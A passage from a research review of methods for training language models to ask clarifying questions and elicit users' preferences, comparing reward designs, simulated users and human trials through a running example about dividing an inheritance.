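*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), published four months earlier, focused on the choice between asking and answering. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from a few dozen or a few hundred conversations labelled with the right move at each point. If the right move is to ask, a larger model writes a direct answer as the rejected response. If the right move is to answer, it writes a clarifying question instead. During training, the model also writes its own response, which becomes the rejected one if it makes the wrong move. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the response counts as good only if the final answer is acceptable. DPO then updates the model.

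In one conversation about a company's accounts, a user asked for its total liabilities, which the table listed for two years. A model that had only imitated the training conversations gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2018, and gave the correct figure.

With 50 training conversations about financial tables, the ACT model scored 57.2 on the answers it gave after asking a question, compared with 43.5 for the imitating model. Without the simulated continuation, ACT's score fell to 50.1, although the model was almost as good at choosing between asking and answering. Simulating the continuation mainly taught the model to use the replies, much as in STaR-GATE. In a database task with 250 training conversations, both models made the right choice about whether to ask more than 99% of the time, but only about half of their final queries returned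 the right result.

Chen and colleagues say their biggest limitation is the assumption that there is an objective fact about when clarification is needed. The assumption is reasonable for a question about a table with two years in it, but whether Marta's assistant should ask about her brother's debts depends partly on how much she minds being asked.

### Recovering a profile one answer at a time

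Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google began with the answers and worked backwards in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025). Each of their profiles describes a film viewer. One likes action, adventure, fantasy and comedy, enjoys silly humour, favours the directors Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay and Ron Howard, and has limited interest in animated musical dramas.

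Gemini 2.0 first sorts the entries from general to specific and writes questions that would reveal them. The system then removes the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, the view on animated musicals, then the directors, then the humour, and so on until it removes the genres. Each removal provides one training example, in which the smaller Gemma model is given the remaining profile and must produce the question that would recover the entry just removed. These examples teach Gemma to start with genres when the profile is empty and to ask more specific questions as it fills up. Diffusion models, which learn to create images by removing noise step by step, inspired the idea.

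Like the others, this method hides information, but it trains Gemma to reproduce Gemini's question at each step instead of ranking questions by their outcome. The researchers check the outcome only after training, in a test where Gemma starts with an empty profile and asks up to ten questions. A simulated user answers from the full profile, and the researchers compare the recovered profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

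The trained model asked about genres and periods first, about directors and visual style later, and about special effects and atmosphere towards the end. It also benefited from seeing its earlier questions along with the answers, which kept it from repeating itself. The results depended partly on which model played the user. When an ordinary Gemini model did so instead of a specially trained one, it more often failed to find answers that were in the profile, and the scores were lower.

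Recovering a profile resembles maximising information gain. Learning what a viewer thinks of special effects raises the scores even if it wouldn't change which film the system recommends, and the researchers didn't test the recommendations. The profiles have some connection to real preferences, since a language model wrote them from people's film ratings and earlier work found that they helped predict those ratings. But if a viewer cares about something the profile leaves out, such as avoiding films about illness, no question in the training data would bring it up.

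### Hiding what people had actually written

More recently, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, selected 4,930 detailed requests that users had sent to a commercial assistant, listed the goals and details in each, and removed some of those goals and details from the request. For instance, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article". The model has to find out that the user wants a summary in five bullet points that focuses on the economic implications.

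Their training method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations in advance. A large model that can see the missing details proposes several questions at each point, and a simulated user answers them. Each question then gets a reward of

R(q) = V(q) + α · min(n, n_max),

where *n* is the number of missing details that the answer reveals, up to a limit of *n_max*, and *α* sets their weight. *V(q)* is the average result of the conversations that could follow, based on how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, with a deduction for each turn. A question that reveals nothing gets a below-average reward because it wastes a turn.

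The model learns by comparing the questions available at the same point in a conversation. A good second question can therefore be rewarded even if the third was useless, whereas STaR-GATE keeps or discards whole conversations. Because the map is prepared in advance, training also takes less compute than online reinforcement learning, where a simulated user has to answer questions throughout.

In tests, seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11% of underspecified requests. After training with DialogGRPO, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 elicited the missing information for over 88% of the underspecified requests, without asking too much about complete ones. Researchers have known for some years how to make models ask more questions, but the models people use still mostly answer at once. *Let Me Clarify* (2026),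 which describes several of the earlier methods, also notes that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice".

The details come from real requests, so at least one person thought each was worth mentioning. But the model gets the same reward for every detail it finds out, whether that is that the user wants five bullet points or that they care about the economic implications.

### Who answered the questions

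The table compares the six main methods.

| Method | What the model can't see | Who answers | What the researchers score | What real people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 assistant (2022) | The intended reading of a vague question | Labellers in the training data, a copy of GPT-3 in the tests | Exact answers, in the tests only | The clarifying questions and the replies to them |
| STaR-GATE (March 2024) | A persona written by GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x7B | How probable the conversation makes GPT-4's ideal reply | Nothing beyond the requests |
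| ACT (June 2024) | What the user of a table, text or database is looking for | A language model | Whether the model rightly asked or answered, and the final answer | Some of the starting conversations |
| Double-turn preferences (October 2024) | Which answer each user wants | A trained simulator, then GPT-4 in the tests | The share of users who get that answer | The search queries and accepted answers |
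| Profile recovery (October 2025) | A viewer's tastes in film | A trained copy of Gemma | Overlap with the full profile, in the tests only | The ratings behind the profiles |
| DialogGRPO (2026) | Goals and details removed from a request | A language model | Details recovered and coverage of the final answer | The original requests |

None of these methods had a real overseer answer the model's own questions during training, and simulated users also replaced people in the tests. Zhang, Knox and Choi designed their procedure so that human annotators could reply to each question and judge the model's answer, but they used simulated users instead. Simulated users are hard to avoid because training takes so many conversations. Each round of STaR-GATE needs 125,000, ten for each of 12,500 combinations. Each of the ten also has to start afresh, whereas a real person would remember the earlier questions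 and might have changed their mind because of them.

The hidden information is also complete before the model asks its first question. This works better for a fact like the year of a balance sheet than for Marta's views on caregiving, which she may form while answering. Developers could hide something closer to a person's values, such as the decisions that participants in the kidney studies made, and score questions by how well the model predicts those decisions from the answers. But those participants are no longer available to answer, so a language model would have to reply for them, using a record that shows which patients they chose but not why.

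## Training by reinforcement learning with simulated users

Two developers who trained Marta's assistant with the same simulated user and algorithm could get very different questions from it if they rewarded different things. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many questions, a formula or another model scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score rises when an answer would change a moral verdict, the assistant should learn to ask who nursed Marta's father. If it rises when the conversation seems engaging, the assistant may learn to ask how she is coping. If it rises with every hidden detail the assistant recovers, the questions will depend on what the developers chose to hide. Researchers have trained models with each of these rewards.

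### Questions that could change a verdict

Offering someone a cup of coffee is usually kind, but offering one to a toddler is irresponsible. "Who did you offer it to?" is therefore more useful to ask than "When did you offer it?", because the answer could change the judgement. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) rewards a model for asking questions whose possible answers lead to different judgements.

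They used Delphi, an existing model that reads a short description of an action and gives the probabilities that it is bad, OK or good. Delphi had learned from 1.7 million examples of what people generally find acceptable. Each training step works like this:

1. The model in training writes a question about a situation, such as offering someone coffee.
2. A second model makes up two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict and one that should weaken it.
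3. A third model merges each answer with the situation, giving "offering coffee to a colleague" and "offering coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi judges both versions. The further apart its probabilities are, the higher the reward.

The distance between the two judgements is their Jensen-Shannon divergence,

r = H( ½P_s + ½P_w ) − ½H(P_s) − ½H(P_w),

where *P_s* and *P_w* are Delphi's probabilities after the strengthening and the weakening answer, and *H* is entropy. This is the same calculation as the information gain in the example of the siblings, with two answers in place of four models. Suppose Delphi gives the toddler version a probability of 0.9 for "bad" and 0.1 for "OK", and the colleague version 0.1 for "OK" and 0.9 for "good". The question about who received the coffee then earns 0.90 bits. If Delphi judges coffee in the morning and coffee in the afternoon alike, the question about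 the time earns nothing.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 situations. Crowd workers first screened out irrelevant and uninformative questions. For each remaining question, they judged the situation and said whether they could think of one answer that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it. The trained model's questions scored 0.44 on this test, and those from the same kind of model without reinforcement learning scored 0.34. A model that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37, which suggests that motives matter a good deal in moral judgement.

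One comparison system scored higher than the trained model on the reward but lower with crowd workers. It wrote up to 14 questions with different opening words and picked the one whose answers changed Delphi's judgments the most. Its average divergence was 0.259, compared with 0.191 for the trained model, but crowd workers rated its questions only 0.35. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated, so a system that searches hard for disagreement will sometimes find Delphi's mistakes. Training the model longer on the same reward might have caused the same problem.

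The formula also gives both answers equal weight, however unlikely one of them is. "Is the coffee poisoned?" would earn a high reward, although almost nobody would say yes. The value of information weights each answer by its probability, so it would be close to zero here. The trained model probably avoids such questions because it first learned to imitate human-written questions, five for each of several thousand situations, and training then penalised it for straying too far from them.

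A more basic limitation is that the person only provides facts for Delphi to judge. Marta's assistant might ask whether her brother gave up a job to nurse their father. If she says he did, the way Delphi weighs sacrifice determines whether he should choose first. Marta may think that nursing a parent is a duty that doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share, but her answer doesn't show this. Most of the crowd workers who produced the questions and Delphi's source data lived in the United States, so the verdicts mainly reflect common American views. For the assistant to learn Marta's values, the reward would have to favour questions whose answers distinguish between people who know the same facts but disagree about the right division.

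### Conversations that seem engaging

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored whole conversations and made engagement an explicit part of the score. Their reward for a conversation is

R = S(result, reference) − min(λ · tokens, 1) + E.

The term *S* measures the quality of the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or how closely a document matches the article the simulated user had in mind. The next term subtracts up to 1 for length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. *E* is a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as interactivity.

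Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the rewards. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and looking two turns ahead was a good compromise between accuracy and expense. In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained model assumed that the user also wanted to remove punctuation and common words. A judge that rated replies for immediate helpfulness preferred this answer, but the reward that looked ahead was clearly higher for a reply that asked what the user needed. Looking ahead corrects the bias against questions that arises when annotators see only the next reply.

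The table compares Llama-3.1-8B when prompted to ask questions with the same model after training with this reward. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Result, prompted | Result, trained | Interactivity, prompted | Interactivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Programming | 11.0 | 13.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

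The trained model did better at every task and used fewer tokens, but its interactivity improved far more than its results did. In document writing, on the scale of the reward, interactivity rose by 0.30 and resemblance to the article by 0.018. If developers simply add the terms, as in the formula, a model can increase its reward much more by becoming more engaging than by finding out more precisely what the user wants.

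Suppose one version of Marta's assistant asks two questions, learns that caregiving matters to her, and proposes a good division. It gets 0.8 for the result, loses 0.3 for length and gets 0.5 for interactivity, for a total of 1.0. Another version asks six friendly questions about the family without learning what should count in the division. It gets 0.6 for the result, loses 0.4 for length and gets 0.9 for interactivity, for a total of 1.1. Training would favour the second version. If interactivity counted half as much, it would favour the first, so the outcome depends on a weight that nobody has derived from what users need.

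Wu and colleagues' main comparison of rewards doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from the interactivity mark, because every version that looked ahead included it. A test on another task gives some indication of what the model learned from the whole reward. After training on programming, the model received questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification of 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, and 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. It had become better at telling the two kinds apart, since the gap between the rates grew from about 7 percentage points to 25, but it was also nearly three times as likely to ask for clarification it didn't need.

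Wu and colleagues tested the trained model with 201 crowd workers, who wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement using the original model, the prompted one or the trained one. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original.

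Participants rated the documents they had just written, and people can be satisfied with a text they haven't examined closely. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, which may have helped a model that asks many questions. The original model's ratings declined between the sixth and ninth turns, perhaps because some participants would have preferred to stop by then.

One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". The reward has no term for this, since the simulated user already has a particular article in mind and the score depends on how closely the document matches it. If a question gives a real person a better idea than the one they started with, the formula counts the new idea as a departure from the goal. (Another participant complained that the model asked for information they had already given.)

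### Details that the developers have hidden

In October 2026, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried a reward with no term for engagement. They trained an assistant that asks about a picture the user wants and then writes a description for an image generator. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs and removed part of each one:

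1. A language model breaks a description into separate details. For each detail, it writes a yes-or-no check and gives a weight for how much the detail matters to the picture.
2. The system draws a number between 1 and 15 and hides that many details, choosing important ones more often.
3. Another language model turns the remaining details into an ordinary request.
4. The assistant asks questions, and a simulated user who has the full description answers them.
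5. The assistant writes its own description, and a judge checks it for each hidden detail.

One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. The hidden details included the black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they were facing, and the blue sky. The reward is the share of hidden details that the final description contains,

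u(y) = Σ_{i∈H} w_i χ_i(y) / Σ_{i∈H} w_i.

Here *y* is the assistant's description, *H* is the set of hidden details, *w_i* is the weight of detail *i*, and *χ_i(y)* is 1 if the description contains that detail and 0 otherwise. In training, Pranav M R and colleagues set all the weights to 1. When they recalculated the test results with the weights from the language model, the ranking of the assistants stayed the same.

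The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, made 32 attempts at each request. Training compared each attempt with the average of its group:

A_j = r_j − (1/32) Σ_k r_k,

where *r_j* is the reward for attempt *j*. Suppose a request has eight hidden details and the average attempt recovers two of them, for a reward of 0.25. An attempt that recovers five earns 0.625, so its advantage is 0.375, and training makes everything the assistant wrote in that attempt more likely. An attempt that recovers only one has a negative advantage. Details that are easy to guess, such as a blue sky, raise the whole group's average, so the assistant has to gain its advantage mostly from what it finds out. The method can't distinguish good questions from bad ones within an attempt, though, and a useless question in a successful conversation gets the same credit as the rest.

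On 78 new pictures, with one question allowed for each hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Training therefore didn't make this assistant better at guessing. Asking questions added about 13 percentage points for the untrained assistant and about 65 for the trained one.

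The assistant was less good at deciding when to stop. When it was allowed up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, it asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than there were details, even though the simulated user would have answered them all. A second version, trained with users who might stop answering at any time, asked 4.8 fewer questions than there were details. Across the tests that let them choose when to stop, the two versions recovered 7 to 13 points less than when the number of questions was fixed. In training, the assistant always had a fixed number of questions to ask, so it never practised deciding whether another was worthwhile.

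In an example from Pranav M R and colleagues, someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. But their reward, like DialogGRPO's, counts every hidden detail equally, so the assistant has no reason to find out what the picture is for unless the purpose is itself a hidden detail.

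### The trial with people

The same researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in a preregistered trial, for which they had published their plan beforehand. They slightly relaxed their planned rule for excluding people who finished too quickly, which affected three participants. Each person completed three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, they saw a photograph, described it in their own words, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. The image generator produced its picture only after the questions ended. The researchers offered a bonus for pictures that closely matched the photograph, which gave people a reason to answer carefully.

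The table shows the averages for each round. The researchers measured similarity to the original using a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers. The first two rows show how much the similarity rose between the person's first request and the final result.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description to original description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
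| Gain in similarity, picture to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

People got closer matches with fewer answers and in less time. The advantage also held when the researchers compared rounds with similar numbers of answers. When people answered no questions or only one, the trained assistant had no significant advantage, which fits the simulated result that the improvement comes from the conversation. Unlike the ratings in Wu and colleagues' study, these results don't depend on how people felt about the assistant. They are good evidence that a model trained with simulated users can learn to get useful information from real ones. But the gains in similarity are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't ask people whether the pictures looked noticeably better. They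 also compared the trained assistant only with the untrained model, not with another way of training a model to ask.

The trained assistant asked for more information at once than the untrained one. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. It tended to ask what should be in the foreground or the background, while the untrained assistant asked about single facts, such as the colour of some lanterns. With the simulated user, 31% of answers to the trained assistant contained at least two hidden details, although the researchers had instructed it to give one at a time. Almost all of these details were relevant to the question, so the assistant wasn't simply tricking the simulated user into reciting the description. But the reward did not penalise long questions or answers, and broad questions recovered more details.

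It is less clear why people stopped sooner with the trained assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Long questions may also have worn them out. People answered fewer questions and finished earlier with the trained assistant, but they had more to read and write, so whether it was less of a burden depends on the measure.

The participants could look at the photograph whenever they liked, so "What should be included in the background?" was an easy question for them. The equivalent for Marta would be "What should we take into account when dividing the belongings?", which more or less asks her to solve her own problem. She might mention her brother's debts and forget the nursing, or give a principle that she would drop as soon as she saw what it meant for the car. The assistant might learn more by asking her to choose between two particular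 siblings. The trial shows that training can improve an assistant's questions about something the person already knows. It couldn't test questions about a value that the person hasn't settled, because the photograph stayed the same while the participants described it.

### How simulated users differ from people

People in the trial stopped sooner when the questions were better, but the impatient simulated users stopped at points the researchers chose at random, regardless of what the assistant asked. Training with these simulated users also didn't prepare the assistant for impatience. When tested on impatient simulated users with a fixed number of questions, the version trained on such users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1%.

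Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant talks to a customer and carries out a task. An assistant based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. Smaller models without special training had the opposite effect, lowering its success rate by about 15 points. A developer who tested only with the commercial models would have overestimated the assistant's success rate by about 20 points. An assistant trained with overly helpful simulated customers also gets little practice with people who are vague or leave things out.

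Training with less forthcoming simulated users doesn't necessarily help a model deal with them. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 40% of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible". With these masked replies, the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with customers who said everything fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on shop tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on booking tasks. Models trained with masked replies did no better under the same conditions, scoring 39.2% and 74.8%.

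Asking more often didn't help much. On the booking tasks, Bao and colleagues told the models in the prompt that replies might be incomplete, which made them ask about five times as often after a masked reply. The trained model's success fell by 1.2 points, and an untrained model's rose by 1.9. Asking was difficult to do well because the models didn't know what they were missing, and they listed as missing about half of the details they had already received. When the researchers restored the original reply at 150 places where a needed detail seemed to have been lost, success rose by 11 points. A single request to repeat at the right moment recovered up to 41% of that gain, although only 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking every time something was inaudible recovered 12%.

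A better way of giving credit for individual moves did help. In Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, before each action the assistant notes what the task requires, what information is still missing and how its last steps turned out. Training then compares moves from different attempts that had reached the same situation. If the assistant lacks the date of a booking in two attempts, and asks for it in one but repeats a failed search in the other, the question can get more credit than the search. The usual method, which was used in the training with hidden picture details, gives every move in an attempt the same credit.

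With masked customers in the booking tasks, STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5% and a 2-billion-parameter model's from 72.0% to 76.8%. The smaller model asked more questions with STAGPO than with the other methods but needed fewer customer replies, 5.9 per conversation compared with 7.3 to 10.3. Having the assistant write notes didn't help without the new way of comparing moves. The larger model reached 80.8% with masked customers even when it was trained with STAGPO on fully informative ones, so the improvement depended more on the training method than on making the customers difficult.

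All of these customers were simulated, and the assistant could tell from the word "inaudible" that it had missed something. Real people usually give no such sign when they leave something out. If Marta doesn't mention that one brother nursed their father, perhaps because it seems too obvious to her, her message still looks complete.

Phan and colleagues tried to make the simulated user more realistic. They trained it on human conversations, including some in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to show 13 kinds of behaviour they had found in real conversations, such as judging by criteria it hadn't stated, gradually raising its demands, and failing to cooperate when asked for clarification. They then used this simulator, MIMESIS, to train an assistant.

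Across eight kinds of task and nine other simulated users, assistants trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The score rose to 31.1 when a coach model also turned the simulated user's private thoughts into notes on how the assistant could have replied better. Training with difficult users therefore helped here, although it did not in Bao and colleagues' experiments. This may be because masking deletes sentences at random, whereas unstated criteria and rising demands follow patterns that an assistant can learn to expect. Phan and colleagues tested these assistants only on simulated users, although they cite a study by Suh and colleagues in which 283 people tried assistants trained with different simulators.

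A simulated user can also supply the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) started from real conversations with ChatGPT, in which people rarely said what they thought of a reply. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro classified their reactions as criticism in 14% of cases and praise in about 1%. It also wrote out what each person might have been thinking, with a rating from 1 to 5. Simulators trained on these conversations privately rate every reply before they write the next message. They matched the statistics of human writing much better than models that were only instructed to act like users, and their ratings agreed with real people's ratings more than those of instructed models of the same size did.

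Naous and colleagues report that these simulators trained better assistants than the instructed ones did. Using the private ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judge model, and cut the computation by more than half. They limited the simulated user's thoughts to things a user could notice, such as whether a reply has the right format or covers every part of a request. This makes the simulator more realistic, but it also means that the assistant isn't penalised for mistakes users wouldn't notice. If Marta's assistant wrote a warm, well-organised letter that left caregiving out of the division, a faithful simulation of her might well give it a 5.

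## Experiments on what models learn from people's answers

To find out whether the assistant has learned anything about Marta's values, researchers could test how well it predicts judgements of hers that it hasn't seen. A high rating for the letter wouldn't be enough to tell. In the picture-matching trial, people described a photograph in front of them, but in most of the experiments below, participants had to consult their own tastes or moral views.

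### GATE and its five-minute interviews

Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They recruited 388 people, each of whom gave their views in one of three domains: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked the questions and later predicted each person's decisions.

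Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked one of three kinds of question for five minutes:

- invented cases for the person to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health;
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child;
- open questions, such as how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread.

People could answer any of these questions at whatever length they liked. GPT-4 asked one participant about taking a loaf of bread from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. The participant accepted doing this to feed their family but not to get back at the company. From that answer, GPT-4 could learn how the participant judged this case and that motive might matter in others. Li and colleagues had first tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself and lost track of the task.

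For comparison, other participants had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article domain, two further groups labelled real news stories. The system drew one group's stories at random and spread the other's across 15 clusters of similar stories. Each combination of method and domain had 19 to 31 participants. Afterwards, everyone in a domain judged the same test cases.

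GPT-4's basic score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answers, but Li and colleagues also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly. They recalculated GPT-4's predictions for each minute of the interview, plotted the improvement over time and measured the area under the curve. Suppose that before the interview GPT-4 gives Marta's decisions an average probability of 0.50. A fast interview raises this to 0.58 in the first minute and then adds nothing. A slow interview raises it by 0.02 every minute and reaches 0.60 at the end. If straight lines join the points, the fast interview scores

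½ × 0.08 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.36,

and the slow one scores ½ × 5 × 0.10 = 0.25. The fast interview wins, although the slow one ends with better predictions. That is a sensible preference if Marta has only a minute to spare. It is less sensible if the assistant will keep her answers in a profile for years.

### What the questions added in each domain

The table gives the results on this measure. The last two rows are for open questions, which did best overall.

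| | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 121 | 84 |
| Test cases | 16 | 28 | 54 |
| Questions compared with no information | All three kinds significantly better | All three kinds significantly better | Only invented cases significantly better |
| Open questions compared with a written paragraph | Significantly better | About equal | Significantly better |
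| Open questions compared with labelled articles | Significantly better | Not tested | Not tested |

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues reported that people's answers to GPT-4's questions were "often more informative" than paragraphs or labels. The abstract of the 2025 conference version claims a significant advantage only for articles and email addresses, and a match with existing methods in moral reasoning. The experiment and group sizes are the same in both versions. Li and colleagues had already acknowledged in the preprint's results that they had too few participants to establish an advantage in the moral domain, so the later abstract summarizes the same evidence more carefully.

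The advantage for email addresses is less impressive because the questions were compared with a weak baseline. Predictions based on people's written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions based on no information about their preferences, perhaps because people misdescribed their own rules. The result also depended on the model that made the predictions. When Li and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, open questions no longer did as well in this domain. For example, one participant said that an address doesn't need a dot after the @ sign. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu", although their answer didn't rule out a dot. GPT-4 had correctly predicted from the same answer that they would accept it.

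The result for articles is more robust. Open questions still beat every alternative when GPT-4o made the predictions, and Mixtral, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4 at both asking and predicting. But Mixtral tended to stay on one topic. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else, and when they begged to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario.

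When Li and colleagues ignored speed and compared only the predictions after five minutes, asking questions still generally produced better predictions, but the difference was often not statistically significant. They conclude that GATE learns quickly and then levels off. The evidence that questions save time is stronger than the evidence that they lead to a better understanding of the person in the end.

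### Why moral judgements gained least

All three kinds of questions improved GPT-4's predictions about people's moral views, but none was clearly more helpful than a paragraph that people wrote unaided. Chance may be part of the reason, since each group in the moral domain had only about 30 people, and yes-or-no questions did do better than paragraphs on average, though not significantly.

The narrowness of the subject probably mattered too. Li and colleagues call their moral task very simplistic, and five minutes is plenty of time to write about stealing bread but too little to describe everything one likes to read. People who wrote paragraphs rated how well they had covered their preferences, before and after seeing the test cases. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles but only from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread. If this explanation is right, questions should help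 more with a subject like inheritance, where people are more likely to forget something important.

A more worrying possibility is that a person's answer to one moral question doesn't reliably predict their answer to another. Someone who would steal for a starving child may be unsure about taking back a loaf that the shopkeeper had stolen from them. The test scenarios drew on a wide range of moral philosophies, so a conversation could easily miss the consideration that decided a case. People also change their answers to hard moral questions, as the kidney studies found. No participant judged the same bread scenario twice, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been.

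Participants felt that GPT-4's questions raised more considerations they hadn't thought of in the moral and email domains than in the article domain, yet the questions had their clearest advantage with articles. A new consideration may well help a person think, but the model learns from it only if the person reaches a view during the conversation and states it. Marta, for example, might give a vague answer to a question about caregiving and make up her mind only when she sees the test cases.

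Li and colleagues also checked whether language models could stand in for the participants. Their simulated people included a Kantian, a utilitarian and an ethical egoist. The methods that worked best with simulated people tended to work best with real ones for articles and email addresses, but not in the moral domain. The simulations relied on GPT-4 and short descriptions, and better ones may now be possible. Still, this result is a reason for developers to be cautious about applying the training methods of the last two sections to values, since those methods depend on simulated users.

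Two features of the test could have affected the scores in every domain. Participants could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases, and some did. The researchers had told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said, but couldn't check whether they did. Anyone who copied their earlier answers would have been easier to predict. The interviews might also have changed people's views. Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found no shift. However, this comparison can't detect changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

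### OPEN and the problem of using the answers

GPT-4 chose its questions in these interviews without calculating what it would learn from them. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the choice to a statistical model and left the wording to GPT-4. Their system, OPEN, works like this:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
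2. The statistical model makes many guesses at how much weight the person gives each feature. The guesses vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. It considers every comparison between two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into an ordinary question and invents an example article for each option.
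5. The statistical model shifts its guesses towards those that fit the person's answer, and returns to the third step.

The statistical model predicts which of two real articles a person will choose. GPT-4 first identifies each article's features, and the model adds up the person's weights for them. It then converts the difference between the two totals into a probability, using the same formula as reward models. Suppose a reader gives science a weight of 1.5, politics 0.5 and celebrities −0.5. An article about a celebrity scientist scores 1.0 and one about politics scores 0.5, so the reader has about a 62% chance of picking the article about the scientist.

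As in GATE, participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. Handa and colleagues assigned 39 to 48 people to each of six combinations of question type and predictor, and measured how much and how quickly accuracy improved. OPEN did better than GATE-style open questions with GPT-4 as the predictor.

The other combinations suggest that OPEN's advantage came mainly from its statistical model, which made much better predictions from the answers to OPEN's comparisons than GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than those comparisons. The choice of question also had some effect, since OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than GPT-4's comparisons when the same statistical model was used for both. Combining open questions with the statistical model would be an obvious next step, but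 in its current form the model can't read free text. Much of the improvement in STaR-GATE also seemed to come from the model learning to use people's answers.

The wording of the questions also mattered. One group received OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of features and had to work out what each list meant. One participant in this group wrote, "I was thoroughly confused," and the group's answers were significantly less useful.

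Simply asking people what matters most to them would not have worked. Handa and colleagues had participants rank the ten features by importance and turned the rankings into weights in two ways, but neither predicted people's choices well. A ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. If Marta says that care counts for more than need, the assistant still can't tell whether a few weekends of nursing should outweigh a large debt.

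People were also poor judges of how much a model had learned about them. Those who answered comparisons written by GPT-4 at first rated the questions as covering their preferences well. Their ratings dropped significantly after they saw the test articles, and the predictions were no more accurate than those from other methods. This is apparent engagement as defined earlier, and it would have looked like learning if the study had collected only the first rating.

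OPEN has so far been tried only on news articles. Adding up weights is a reasonable way to describe a person's taste in reading, but it would work less well for describing the views of someone who thinks that debt should count only when nobody has nursed the parent.

### Learning what one person means by respect

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) tested whether a conversation could capture what an individual means by a value. Their 21 participants watched clips of a simple computer game in which four figures each own an orchard on a small grid, and one of them moves around picking apples and collecting litter. Participants judged whether that figure behaved respectfully.

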